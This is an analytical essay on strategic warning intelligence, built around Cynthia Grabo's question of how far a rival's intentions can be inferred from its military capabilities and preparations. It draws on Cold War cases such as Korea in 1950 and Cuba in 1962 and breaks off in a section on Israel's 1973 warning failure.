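# Inferring an Adversary's Intentions from Its Capabilities and Preparations

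## Strategic warning and Cynthia Grabo's question

Strategic warning is a judgment, passed to those who can act on it, that a rival is probably preparing hostile action. Intelligence services mainly warn of military attack, and they seldom know whether the rival has decided to attack. Suppose a government has called up reservists, moved divisions to a neighbour's border and filled the fuel depots behind them. The neighbour's analysts can see most of this, but they have no report that the government has decided to attack. It may not have decided, and may be waiting for an answer to a demand. The neighbour's leaders still want to know whether an attack is coming, because reinforcing a border or arranging talks takes days or weeks.

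Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst with some twenty-five years' experience of this problem, asked in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) how far an analyst can infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities and preparations.

### The basic terms

Suppose two countries, Arda and Belmar, face each other across a wide river with few bridges. In peacetime, Belmar's analysts list what they would expect Arda to do before an invasion, including bringing pontoon bridges up to the river. That entry is an *indicator*, an action listed in advance that analysts would expect a rival to take before attacking. One spring, a train passenger reports seeing flatcars carrying pontoons towards the river. Her report is an *indication*, a report or observation which suggests that such an action is under way. Grabo complained that non-specialists confuse the two words and so lose the distinction between what analysts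 expect and what they have some reason to think is happening. An indication can be weak or ambiguous, and Grabo included photographs, diplomatic notes, fragments of agent reporting and even the absence of something.

Arda's *capability* is what it could do with the forces, supplies and organisation it has in place. Before the pontoons arrive, it may have ten divisions near the river but no way to get them across. Moving the pontoons is a *preparation*, a step that raises the capability or readiness to carry out a particular action. Arda's *intention* is what it means to do, which could range from a general goal of recovering a lost province to a signed order to cross on Tuesday. *Direct evidence* is information from inside Arda's decision-making, such as a copy of that order or an account from a minister who was present at the discussions. The train passenger supplied no direct evidence,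 because the pontoons she saw could also have been for an exercise or a bluff.

### What counts as strategic warning

Practitioners distinguish strategic from tactical warning by how much time remains. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) describes tactical warning as notice to a commander that an attack is under way, or so close that the attacking forces can't be recalled. A radar operator can give it. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take military countermeasures and perhaps diplomatic ones. It need not include the timing of the attack. An analyst may be able to judge an attack probable months ahead, or only the day before.

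Official definitions of strategic warning have changed. A CIA memorandum, *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), recorded a definition that covered only the Soviet Union, the Warsaw Pact, China and North Korea. It called for the earliest possible warning that one of them was "considering" military action beyond its borders, even if it had not yet decided to act. The directive quoted in the CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981) named no adversaries and covered any threat of hostilities against the United States or likely to involve its forces. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) reviewed the literature, consulted practitioners and still found little agreement. He recommended phasing out the words "strategic" and "tactical", arguing that the contrast creates misunderstanding in practice.

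Grabo cared more about two properties of any warning than about its label. First, a warning is a probability, because nobody can prove in advance that an event will happen if it depends on other people's decisions. In the last week of August 1939, no analyst could have proved that war was imminent in Europe, though nearly everyone expected it. Second, an analyst's judgment becomes a warning only when the policymaker receives it and knows that he has received it.

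Her example is Korea in 1950. American and allied forces first detected Chinese troops in late October. On 15 November an interagency committee in Washington reached a judgment that Grabo considers substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. Nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences against an attack, and the main Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Grabo attributes the outcome largely to a failure to act on the committee's judgment, whereas historians usually call it an intelligence failure.

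### From Pearl Harbor to the Watch Committee

All the major powers tried to anticipate enemy operations during the Second World War, but warning became a separate branch of American intelligence only afterwards. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 had discredited the idea that wars begin with visible escalation and a declaration, and long-range weapons made another surprise attack more dangerous.

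The first lists of indicators date from 1948. After the communist coup in Prague that February, British and American analysts began looking for signs that the Red Army would seize Berlin. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter in the history *The Next War*, British analysts drew up a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and shared it with the Americans, who seem to have expanded it to 112 indicators. The British cut that list to 81 and adopted it. In late 1949 the American agencies were asking each other to name "Check List officers" to follow the evidence on each item. By January 1950 the US Army thought this arrangement too weak, and officials were still negotiating the charter of a stronger committee when North Korea invaded the South in June.

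That committee, the Watch Committee, took its lasting form in the autumn of 1950. It brought together the main intelligence agencies to alert the government to any intention by the Soviet Union or its allies to start a war. A permanent staff, the National Indications Center, followed in 1954. Patton, an officer who worked in the system, described a staff of 25 and a fixed weekly schedule in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article for a CIA journal. The agencies screened incoming information from Friday to Monday. On Wednesday morning the committee spent two or three hours on the evidence and drafted its conclusions in the meeting, and the printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis the committee could work much faster, and occasionally a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after members were called to meet.

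Patton believed that joint deliberation kept the committee from raising false alarms. But critics in the 1970s complained that the committee's reports said only what every agency could accept, and Grabo, who wrote for the committee, observed that in crisis after crisis a minority within each agency had come closest to the correct judgment. On 3 March 1975 the government replaced the committee and its Center with a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts, who could publish their own assessment and record disagreements. Three years later a National Intelligence Officer for Warning became responsible for the whole field. By then the field had widened. Of the 31 alert memoranda issued after the post was created, the CIA counted 24 on places other than the Soviet Union and China.

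### Indicator lists and their limits

An indicator list begins with the steps any attacker must take: supplying its forces, moving or at least alerting them, and issuing an order. Analysts then add what they know of the country's military doctrine and what it did in its last crisis. Grabo considered a past crisis most useful when it had ended in fighting, because if it had faded away, nobody could be sure which of the observed steps had been preparations for war.

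The lists grew long, and mobilisation alone could take up a dozen or more entries. Patton planned separate lists for air force preparations, civil defence, military medicine and the weather service, and others for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice that some underground stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from their usual places, which would support a suspicion that late-stage civil defence measures had begun.

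Patton also sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range to immediate. The first covered the slow building of forces, which need not commit a state to war, and the last covered steps so urgent and expensive that they seemed to commit it. He hoped the stages would show both how near an attack was and how committed the enemy had become. By the early 1970s, Grabo reported, most lists had dropped the distinction between long-term and short-term preparations because experience had shown that the timing was misleading. The Soviet Union compressed its preparations against the Hungarian revolt of 1956 into a few days, while some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 had waited near the border for three months. Her objection is a reason not to use the stages to estimate when an attack will come, but expensive and urgent steps may still be some evidence of commitment.

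The two also defined an indicator differently. For Patton it was a major action that the Soviets *must* take before they were ready to fight; for Grabo, it was a step that an adversary *should or may* take. Grabo's looser definition covers more preparations but makes a blank entry harder to interpret. A firm finding that no pontoons have moved counts heavily against an invasion if Arda cannot invade without them, but much less if it might use boats instead.

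Grabo wrote that simply ticking items off an indicator list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a great national mobilisation, she wrote, may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and the best collection system will observe even fewer of them. The last steps before an attack are among the hardest to detect in time. An attack could therefore come next week even if analysts have ticked few items.

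When indicator lists were new, State Department officials worried that approved indicators would lead to a "mechanical handling" of the work. The US Air Force nevertheless built wall displays of indications, and some people proposed a machine that would combine coded and weighted reports into a "temperature" reading, with a predicted area and time of danger. Patton and his colleagues held back from this approach, though he did not rule it out for good. The reports were often uncertain, and the weights would be even more so, since they would only be somebody's immediate judgment of what each report meant.

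The meaning of a tick also depends on what counts as normal, which changes over time. In *A Watchman for All Seasons*, another article from the CIA journal, Davis gives the example of the Soviet naval squadron in the Mediterranean. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Soviet Union did not keep a surface squadron there all year round. Soon afterwards one was always there, and analysts could no longer infer much from its presence. The problem had been worse in Korea, where North Korean troops had repeatedly been active near the border before June 1950, and each time they had turned out to be preparing for manoeuvres.

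The method is least useful when an attack needs little visible preparation. A 1954 American estimate put the warning time at between thirty days and six months if the Soviet Union mobilised for a full-scale attack. It added that by 1957 the warning might be only a few hours, or only what radar could provide. Davis thought a surprise strike with missiles alone might produce virtually no indicators.

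Patton noted a different gap that bears more closely on Grabo's question. In a local confrontation, the buildup for a limited attack may already be complete even though the leaders have made no political decision to use it. Every military item on the list could then be positive, and the analyst would still have to judge whether the leaders meant to attack.

Grabo may have valued a list most for the work of compiling it, which forced analysts to learn in detail how a particular country goes to war. Once a crisis began, she preferred a chronology. The analyst enters every report, rumour and anomaly under the date the event happened, not the date the news arrived, and includes moves by his own side that might have provoked a reaction. In the invented case, news that Arda has cancelled all military leave might reach Belmar two weeks after the passenger's report about the pontoons. If the chronology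 shows that both events happened on the same day, Belmar's analysts have some reason to suspect that a single decision led to both, and that it was made around that date.

### Grabo's career and her thesis

Army Intelligence recruited Grabo from the University of Chicago shortly after Pearl Harbor, and she worked as an intelligence analyst for the US government from 1942 to 1980. From 1949 she specialised in strategic warning. She joined the staff of the National Indications Center and served the Watch Committee as a senior researcher and writer throughout its existence, from 1950 to 1975, before moving to the staff that succeeded it.

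Grabo wrote her main work for colleagues. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, published her *Handbook of Warning Intelligence* as a classified document in the summer of 1972. Two more classified volumes followed, the last in 1974. The short 1987 monograph outlined her approach for outsiders. In 2002, *Anticipating Surprise* condensed the three volumes into one unclassified book, with examples mostly from the Second World War and the Cold War.

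Grabo argued that an analyst who sees an extraordinary buildup of military force should give warning without waiting for proof that the leaders have decided to use it. Such a buildup, she wrote, is "often the single most important and valid indication of intent", since states do not ordinarily pay for one without expecting to use it. The inference is only probable. It becomes stronger the larger the buildup is and the more it departs from normal military behaviour, and convincing evidence to the contrary can defeat it.

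## The dispute over estimating capabilities or intentions

Grabo's thesis conflicts with an old military rule that intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what he intends to do. Part of the dispute arises because people use the word "intention" to mean several different things.

### Four meanings of intention

Arda's government may have wanted its lost province back for fifty years. That is a long-term goal, and governments can hold one for generations without planning a war over it. In the spring, ministers may agree to invade if Belmar has not handed over the province by June, which is a conditional plan. If the deadline passes and they settle on invasion, they have made a decision, though they can still drop it before anyone drafts an order. The order is the signed instruction to cross the river on Tuesday.

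Frank Stech, who studied the estimation of intentions for the US Navy around 1980, wanted to define the word more narrowly. The Nautilus Institute's *Political and Military Intention Estimation* (2012), which summarizes one of his reports, describes his call for definitions that separate an adversary's intentions from its motivations, goals and capabilities. Arda's wish for the province would then not count as an intention. The separation is useful because evidence of a goal is only weak evidence of a decision. Belmar's analysts could learn little from fifty years of speeches about the province about what Arda has decided to do this June.

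Sometimes an adversary has not yet made the decision that analysts are trying to discover. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, distinguished between facts that some foreign official knows and matters that nobody knows yet. Some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers the country had, but perhaps nobody knew what Soviet policy in Cuba would be a year later. The leaders might have agreed to leave it open, or they might settle it and reverse themselves a year later. If they had left it open, even a spy in the cabinet room could report only that they had not decided.

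The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a useful test of these distinctions, applied here to the United States. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, the Soviet Union agreed, and the United States did not attack. Some people argued that nobody could therefore have drawn any conclusion about American intentions. Grabo disagreed. She believed that an attack had been likely, that the Soviet leaders gave way because they thought so too, and that the United States did not attack because it no longer had to. She was describing a *conditional intention*, an intention to act unless some demand is met or some event occurs. On her account, the American goal was to get rid of the missiles, and the plan was to attack if they stayed. The Soviet leaders could read that plan correctly even if the United States had not made a final decision or issued an order.

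The outcome is consistent with her reading but does not confirm it, because the Soviet leaders would also have withdrawn the missiles if President Kennedy had been bluffing and they had believed him. Only evidence from inside the American government could separate the two explanations, and Grabo offers none to show that an attack was likely. The case does support the narrower claim that the absence of an attack does not prove a warning wrong. It also suggests that analysts should, when they can, state the condition on which an attack depends. If Belmar's ministers hear that Arda will probably attack unless it gets the province, they learn that they have a choice, and nobody can later call the warning false because they gave the province up.

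### The capabilities-only rule

The rule grew out of US Army doctrine, and Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates* traces it to the years after the First World War. Under the earlier doctrine, an intelligence officer estimated the enemy's mission and then deduced what the enemy might do to carry it out. Reformers thought this encouraged officers to try to read the enemy's mind. Just before the Second World War, an instructor at the army's staff college settled the argument with the example of the German general von Kluck, who changed his mind four times in one day of the First World War and issued three different orders, so that even a correct estimate of his intentions might have been wrong within hours.

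Under the new doctrine, the intelligence officer worked out the enemy's capabilities. The commander then had to weigh each of his own possible courses of action against every one of those capabilities before choosing.

The argument for this was partly that observers can count forces, whereas intentions are hidden in a few people's heads and can change overnight. It takes months to raise a division and days or weeks to move one, so a defence prepared against what the enemy has will still be useful if he changes his mind. The argument was also that a commander who relies on a guess about the enemy's plans may lose his army if he is wrong. Grabo accepted this for commanders in the field, and she thought the Allies had broken the rule in Korea in 1950 by advancing on the presumption that China did not intend to intervene.

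Some scholars still defend the claim that intentions are hidden. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, an article in *International Security*, argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. That would count against inferring intentions from a military buildup, which is a form of behaviour. But the article disputes the view of scholars who think great powers can be *confident* about one another's intentions, whereas Grabo claimed only that an attack could be judged probable.

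The claim that intentions change overnight is mostly true of decisions and orders. Kluck's orders changed during the day, but his goal of defeating the armies in front of him presumably did not. Leaders can abandon a conditional plan quickly, but they may also keep it for years.

Accounts differ on how strict the rule was. Stech writes in *Estimates of Peacetime Soviet Naval Intentions* that American military analysts were explicitly banned from estimating intentions as recently as the 1950s. Kehm, writing in that decade, described a milder rule. Under army manuals, intelligence officers were supposed to say which capabilities the enemy was more likely to use if they had evidence for it, and army teaching on strategic intelligence had covered both capabilities and intentions since at least the Second World War. The ban may have been stronger as an attitude than as a written rule, since Kehm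 also reported that officers had come to equate an interest in intentions with mind-reading or using a ouija board.

### The debate in *Studies in Intelligence*

When the CIA began to write estimates for the whole government, it adopted the army's vocabulary. *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal, devoted its January 1956 issue to the concept of capabilities. In the copy released in 2019, the editors ask how far the methods of military intelligence apply to national intelligence, which serves presidents rather than generals.

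The historian Abbot Smith answered in the same issue. *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* defined a capability as a course of action within the power of a foreign nation or organisation that would affect the security interests of the United States if carried out. Putting three divisions across a river within two days is a capability by this definition, but the divisions and pontoons themselves are not. Smith liked the concept because it reduced guesswork. He thought that predicting what a nation *will* do takes divination and luck as well as knowledge, but that an analyst can learn a technique for setting out what it *can* do.

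He then ran into two difficulties. One was how to account for opposition. A "gross" capability leaves out anything that others might do to prevent the action, while a "net" capability includes it. For example, the Soviet Union had the gross capability to launch a general war, and Israel's army of 49,000 had the net capability to defeat any of its immediate neighbours. Policymakers need to know the net capability, but an analyst cannot work it out without knowing how his own side would respond, and intelligence officers were under orders not to meddle in their own side's plans. Smith complained that, as a result, no national estimate gave the probable outcome of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

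Kehm disliked the terms. He thought gross capabilities had no practical meaning, because the Soviet Union could do almost anything if unopposed, and he preferred to define every capability under stated conditions. For example, the Soviet ability to start a small war in Thailand depended on whether Burma and Thailand's allies would support it. Whichever terms one prefers, an accurate count of Soviet divisions would not have been enough to determine what they could achieve, so capabilities are harder to measure than the rule assumes.

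The other difficulty was that any important country could do a vast number of things. Britain could have conquered Iceland in the 1950s, which would have hurt American security, but readers did not want estimates to cover that possibility. Smith therefore let analysts leave out a capability if it served none of the country's objectives, if its leaders were politically, morally or psychologically unlikely to use it, or if using it would do the country more harm than good. These are all judgments about intention, so although Smith had set out to describe what foreign states could do, he could not keep the list to a readable length without considering what they wanted.

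Smith was uneasy about how far to trust such judgments. Few people would have predicted that Tito, the Yugoslav communist leader, would turn against Stalin. So Smith advised that analysts could reject a course of action as improbable but never as impossible, and that they should keep the gravest ones, such as a Soviet war against the United States, in the estimate however unlikely they seemed. He also wanted policymakers to receive a few alternatives, with the reasons for and against each, and to decide for themselves which to plan for.

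A Colonel Kirtland attacked the doctrine more directly and argued that estimates should cover both capabilities and intentions. He objected that only a commander with the stronger force could base decisions on capabilities alone, and that the method neglected capabilities the enemy had yet to develop. Kehm replied convincingly that a weaker commander still needs to know which of his options will hurt him least, and that the doctrine had always meant the capabilities the enemy would have at the time of the action. But he agreed with Kirtland's conclusion and proposed that every estimate include a separate paragraph on enemy intentions, which would either give the evidence for a particular intention or state that there was no reliable evidence.

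Kehm even thought that a government's intentions were easier to determine than an individual commander's, because outsiders can observe the past actions, economic circumstances and internal political pressures that shape them. His main evidence was that the British had understood German intentions well in both world wars, while the Germans had misread the Americans and Russians. This selective reading of two wars shows at most that some governments judged intentions better than others.

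### Grabo's replies

Grabo still encountered the rule when she wrote in the early 1970s, sometimes in the stronger form that intelligence *cannot* judge intentions. She first replied that presidents, Congress and the public expect intelligence agencies to tell them what other countries are going to do. After a surprise, they ask why nobody warned them, and they are rarely satisfied that analysts had noted the capability. This explains why an agency can't avoid judging intentions, but it doesn't show that the agency can do so reliably.

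Her second reply, that capabilities are also hard to establish, is a stronger objection to the rule because they were supposed to be easier to establish than intentions. It had often taken years to work out the *order of battle* of a closed country, the record of its military units with their strength, equipment and location. When forces were moving in secret, the figures could be badly wrong, usually too low. American analysts underestimated the North Korean buildup of 1950 and the North Vietnamese mobilisation of 1965–66, and Grabo wrote that nobody had ever fully established how many troops the Soviet Union used in Hungary in 1956. Supplies were even harder to estimate, and many estimates rested on the assumption that ammunition and fuel would move forward with the troops, though an army without them might have no capability at all. Estimates of new weapons could be too high, as in the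 1950s, when the United States considerably overestimated Soviet missile strength. In October 1962 American analysts thought there were nuclear weapons in Cuba but could not be sure. An army's capability also depends on training, leadership and morale, which cannot be photographed.

These examples show that capabilities can be uncertain, but they don't show that intentions are any less uncertain. Grabo tried to address this by pointing out that analysts judge intentions every day. For months or years they may publish nothing about a Chinese attack on the offshore islands in the Taiwan Strait, because they see no sign that China is preparing one. Their silence amounts to a judgment that China does not intend to attack. Some of them object that intelligence should not judge intentions, but they raise this objection only when the situation changes and they might have to judge that China does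 intend to attack.

This is a fair charge of inconsistency. Grabo's further point, that the daily judgments are usually right, is less convincing. Most countries on most days carry on as before, so an analyst who always predicted no change would also have an excellent record. Such a record is weak evidence that an analyst could recognise the rare occasion when a government has decided on war.

Finally, Grabo argued that intentions are sometimes easier to read than capabilities. For years there was little doubt that North Vietnam meant to send enough supplies through Laos to keep its units in South Vietnam fighting, but it was very hard to estimate how much got through. Captured documents and prisoners sometimes revealed the operations planned for a whole season, but American and allied action might then disrupt the plans so badly that the forces could no longer carry them out. She also asked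 doubters to imagine the German High Command in spring 1944, looking across the Channel at the enormous Allied force in Britain. She thought it would have been ridiculous for the Germans to conclude that they could not judge whether the Allies meant to invade.

In all these cases the war had already begun. Germany knew the Allies were willing to fight and had to work out only what they would do next, and the captured documents from Vietnam and Laos were direct evidence. Grabo called the 1944 case extreme and warned against generalising from it. She also observed that analysts readily draw conclusions from a buildup in wartime but are reluctant to draw them from the same kind of military evidence in peacetime. She saw this reluctance mainly as a psychological hurdle, but it is partly reasonable, because a government at peace may not have decided whether to fight, or may hope to get what it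 wants without fighting.

### The cost of planning for the worst

A field commander usually faces one enemy with a few options, and may be able to prepare for all of them. A government has many neighbours and rivals, and each can do many harmful things. If its analysts list these capabilities without saying which are likely to be used, its leaders have no good way to choose which to prepare for, and the cautious course is to prepare for the worst everywhere.

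Kirtland had complained that the doctrine always led to conservative decisions, but Kehm blamed the people who used it. He recalled a successful officer who taught his subordinates to plan against whatever they thought was the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm pointed out that such a plan rests on an assumption about intention, because it treats the enemy as certain to do his worst. The doctrine called for the course that would best accomplish the mission in the face of *all* the enemy's capabilities, which might mean accepting some risk. Kehm was right about the text, but he conceded that the doctrine made it easier for leaders to be conservative.

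Kent thought worst-case estimates were tempting because an estimator who predicts every danger can't be accused of overlooking one. But his readers may tire of false alarms and ignore him when he has really bad news, or they may be frightened into paralysis or a drastically wrong policy. Worst-case thinking can also distort the measurement of capabilities. Stech (1979), in *Political and Military Intervention Estimation*, argued that analysts who assume the worst when in doubt, and who also assume that the adversary means to build as much as it can, will overestimate its future forces. Their estimate then looks like a count of weapons but depends partly on an assumption about intentions.

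*Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), a conference paper, revisits ten common fallacies in judging Soviet intentions that Raymond Garthoff had identified in 1978. It notes that a measure that could deal with the worst case may be ineffective against a lesser threat, or have serious harmful consequences. If Belmar rushes its whole army to the river because Arda could cross it, it may leave another border open. Arda's ministers, who perhaps wanted only to force talks, will also see an army arriving opposite them.

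### The estimate of September 1962

The opposite mistake is to recognise a capability and then dismiss it because the rival would surely not use it. In his article, Kent defends a famous estimate that is often seen as an example of this mistake. In the summer of 1962, Soviet deliveries of military supplies to Cuba rose steeply. In an estimate issued on 19 September, the American agencies concluded that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They wrote that the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage from putting medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba, but that doing so would be incompatible with Soviet practice and with Soviet policy as they understood it. They thought even a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites.

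Kent denied that his colleagues had ignored evidence. They had no information that the Soviet leaders had decided to send missiles, though that decision was months old by September. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from human observers, made in the six months before photographs revealed the missiles, and found eight that could be connected with them. Kent thought that two or perhaps three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. The aerial photographs taken in September showed no missile sites and repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

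With no direct evidence, the estimators relied on the buildup itself and on precedent. The supplies they could identify were improving Cuba's air and coastal defences. The Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the estimators assumed that those leaders understood how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. They therefore concluded that the Soviet Union would not take so great a risk. Kent explained the error by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He also claimed some vindication, because the American reaction was as strong as the estimators had expected and the Soviet Union had to withdraw.

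Kent conceded more with that last argument than he intended. His estimators had correctly judged how the United States would react, but they needed to judge how Soviet leaders *thought* it would react. The estimate said that a Soviet decision to send bombers and other weapons less provocative than the long-range missiles would depend heavily on whether Moscow expected an American military response. The estimators had identified the right question but assumed that Moscow would answer it as they did. Kent later speculated that American acceptance of setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos might have persuaded Soviet leaders that the United States had gone soft.

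The capabilities-only rule would not have been much better. Analysts who followed it could have told the president that the Soviet Union was able to put missiles in Cuba, a possibility the estimate had already discussed. A worst-case estimate would have been right about the missiles, but Kent argued that the evidence available in September did not support one. John McCone, the head of the CIA, suspected that missiles were coming. The analysts might reasonably have given the possibility more weight and stated what observation would change their judgment. Kent conceded that a revision in early October could have softened "highly unlikely" and drawn attention to a possible new danger, though he doubted it would have moved the government to urgent action.

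The case also shows how hard it is to infer intentions from preparations. A buildup can show that a government means to do something serious without showing what. The estimators examined the buildup, and what they could see fitted the defence of Cuba. They had not yet seen the preparations that would have pointed to long-range missiles.

### Intentions in the light of capabilities

Grabo proposed that analysts come to "logical judgments of intentions in the light of capabilities", rather than replace the study of capabilities with the study of intentions. She wrote that nothing was more important to warning than an accurate and realistic description of capabilities, and that judging intentions without one could be even more dangerous for a government than for a field commander.

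In practice, the military analyst first establishes what the rival can do, without regard to what he expects it to do. Grabo had known analysts who played down evidence of a massive buildup, or even failed to report it, because they thought an attack unlikely. The analyst must then explain in plain language, to people who lack his training, how far the rival outnumbers the defenders, how much effort has gone into supplying its forces, and how unusual the activity is. Grabo thought that leaders had more than once failed to see an attack coming partly because nobody had made this clear to them.

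The analyst waits until then to ask what the rival probably intends, given its goals, its past conduct and the other options open to it. Grabo's argument about extraordinary buildups applies at this stage. If Arda has always kept ten divisions near the river, their presence is weak evidence of what it intends this year. If it has doubled that number since March, called up reservists and brought up enough pontoons to carry the force across, Belmar's analysts have reason to think Arda means to use it, though they still don't know whether its ministers have decided.

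## Direct evidence of leaders' decisions: how rare it is and how far to trust it

Belmar's analysts would not need to infer Arda's intentions if they had a copy of its order to cross the river, or a reliable account of the meeting at which ministers agreed to it. Grabo thought that the only completely reliable indication of an attack is immediate access to the enemy's decision, or to the order that carries it out. Other evidence leaves some doubt, because leaders can still call off an attack after they have agreed to it in principle and their army has finished preparing. Grabo described access to the decision or order as the highest goal of every espionage service, and told analysts to assume that they would not have it.

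### Why direct evidence is scarce

Few people know about a decision to attack, and those who will carry it out may not be among them. In 1956 Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt, and the British government kept the agreement from its own military staff, including the allied commander-in-chief. A spy on that staff could have stolen the invasion plan without learning of the agreement behind it. A spy who does reach the inner circle may soon lose that access, which Grabo called highly vulnerable and perishable.

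There may also be no final decision to report yet. Leaders tend to decide in steps, first authorising preparations in case they are needed, then further preparations, and only later the attack itself. A government that hopes to get its way by threats may put off the last step until it thinks diplomacy has failed, which could be weeks after its troops are ready. Once the troops are in position, the order need go out only a few hours before the attack. An agent at headquarters would have to see the order and report it quickly enough to be of use, and Grabo doubted that even three hours' notice would give political leaders time to make new decisions and carry them out.

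Sometimes outsiders cannot date a decision even with hindsight. On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American and allied forces crossed the 38th parallel. Some twenty years later, Grabo still could not say whether China's leaders had irrevocably decided by that date. She believed that military reasons explained why their troops did not appear until late October, but admitted she couldn't prove it.

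### Why having it may not settle the matter

Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, a paper on the timing of attacks, describes an unusually well-placed source, Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence. Oster told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for his attack in the west, from 12 November 1939 to 10 May 1940, and about the postponements, of which there were said to be 29. He gave a week's notice of the final date, but the Dutch did not alert their forces. The Belgians, who had received many warnings of their own, did alert theirs. The French seem to have ignored their own intelligence service's warning on 9 May that the attack would come the next day.

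Oster's reports had been accurate, but each cancelled date made the next one harder to believe. The Dutch could instead have concluded from the same record that an attack was likely but its date uncertain, because a leader who sets a new date every time he drops one is still giving good evidence that he means to attack.

Postponements are common. Grabo cites a study by Barton Whaley, a researcher on military deception, of 162 operations with a planned starting date. About 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent early and 51 per cent on schedule, so even a genuine order with a date on it would have given the right day only about half the time. Because these three groups make up the whole sample, the study can't show how often leaders abandoned an attack altogether. Whaley thought postponements had unfairly damaged the reputations of several excellent sources, including Oster and Richard Sorge,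 a Soviet spy in Tokyo.

A plan is weaker evidence of a decision than an order is. Arda's general staff has presumably had a plan for crossing the river for decades, and would keep one even under ministers who had no wish to use it. A genuine plan can also be incomplete. On 5 November 1941 the Japanese navy issued a war plan that accurately detailed the coming attacks on the Philippines and Southeast Asia but left out Pearl Harbor, because commanders passed on that part only by word of mouth. An American who obtained the document would have had good reason to trust it, and would have looked for an attack in the Philippines and Southeast Asia rather than at Pearl Harbor.

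Participants can be sincerely wrong too. During the Korean War, American commanders planned a fake amphibious landing. Only the most senior of them knew it was a bluff, and the officers in charge of the naval bombardment and the carriers thought it was real. If one of those officers had been captured, he could have honestly told the enemy that a landing was planned.

Some documents and informants are false from the start. Grabo listed planted orders and false defectors among the ruses that should most concern analysts before a war begins. Analysts who know about these tricks may suspect that a genuine order is a plant. She conceded that a government that knows it is being deceived may still reject the true information and keep the false. She advised analysts to set the doubtful reports aside, start from what reliable sources had established, and watch the enemy's forces, since he would need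 those to attack, whatever his documents contained.

### Timing and the cost of waiting

Leaders could accept all this and still prefer to wait, assuming that the evidence will become clearer as an attack approaches. American estimators made the same assumption in 1966, when they wrote that intelligence would probably give no warning of a Soviet intent to attack until a few hours before, if at all.

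Grabo thought that there were often fewer new signs of preparation in the last days before an attack than a month earlier. The most visible preparations come first, because moving divisions and stocking supplies takes weeks or months and is almost impossible to hide. Commanders then only have to hold staff conferences, inspect the troops, hand out ammunition and pass on the final order, which requires little open activity. They can move units to their starting positions at night and under radio silence. Analysts may mistake this lull for a sign that the adversary's leaders have changed their minds.

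China had threatened to intervene in Korea, but its forces did not react as the allies advanced north in October 1950. The American interagency warning committee therefore reported that it was increasingly probable that China had decided against open intervention. Within a week of the report, allied troops were in contact with Chinese soldiers.

The Japanese made a better judgment in 1945. They watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months, concluded that the Soviet Union would attack their army in Manchuria, and worked out by July that the Soviets would be ready to attack at any time after 1 August. They did not learn the date, however, and had no immediate warning when the attack came around midnight on 8 August.

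Grabo ranked the questions an analyst might try to answer by the chance of getting them right. Analysts have a good chance of judging correctly whether a rival is preparing to attack. They have a smaller chance of telling whether the preparations are complete, a smaller one still of predicting when they will be, and the smallest of naming the day of the attack. Her examples support this order and show that wars can begin without a clear last-minute sign. But almost all of them ended in an attack, so they can't show how many buildups went quiet and then ended without one.

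Suppose Belmar needs ten days to mobilise, and Arda's ministers will send the order to attack six hours before the crossing. Even a spy who forwards the order at once gives Belmar only six hours' warning. If Belmar's ministers wait to see the order before mobilising, they will have to meet the attack with whatever forces are already at the river. They would do better to work out how long each defensive measure takes and start the slow ones on the evidence of the buildup.

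Warning early also has drawbacks. In October 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks and then dropped it, although they still believed it, because their readers had begun to question a warning that had not come true. The offensive began in mid-February, four months after the first forecast.

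Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recalls a meeting at which American military planners spent more than ninety minutes trying to agree on what would count as an unmistakable sign of war. They disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple proposes that military plans should rely on ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness to start a war. This seems right for measures that a government can easily take often. For instance, the US Navy could have dispersed its fleet from Pearl Harbor as a routine precaution, and Grabo thought this would have saved the fleet even though nobody had foreseen the attack. The proposal is much harder to follow for a country that would have to call up its reserves whenever a neighbour held manoeuvres.

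### Israel and Ashraf Marwan, 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Israel relied on reservists to hold its borders. Its planners had assumed that they would have 48 hours' clear warning to call them up.

They had some reason for confidence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser, had been giving rare information to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, for several years. Israeli military intelligence, which was responsible for the national estimate, also had a theory of what Egypt would need before it went to war, which Israelis later called "the concept". According to this theory, Egypt would wait until it had advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles that could offset Israel's air force and hit targets deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory drew on reliable information about how Egypt judged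 its own weakness. Events also seemed to confirm it several times, which made Israel's leaders more confident in it.

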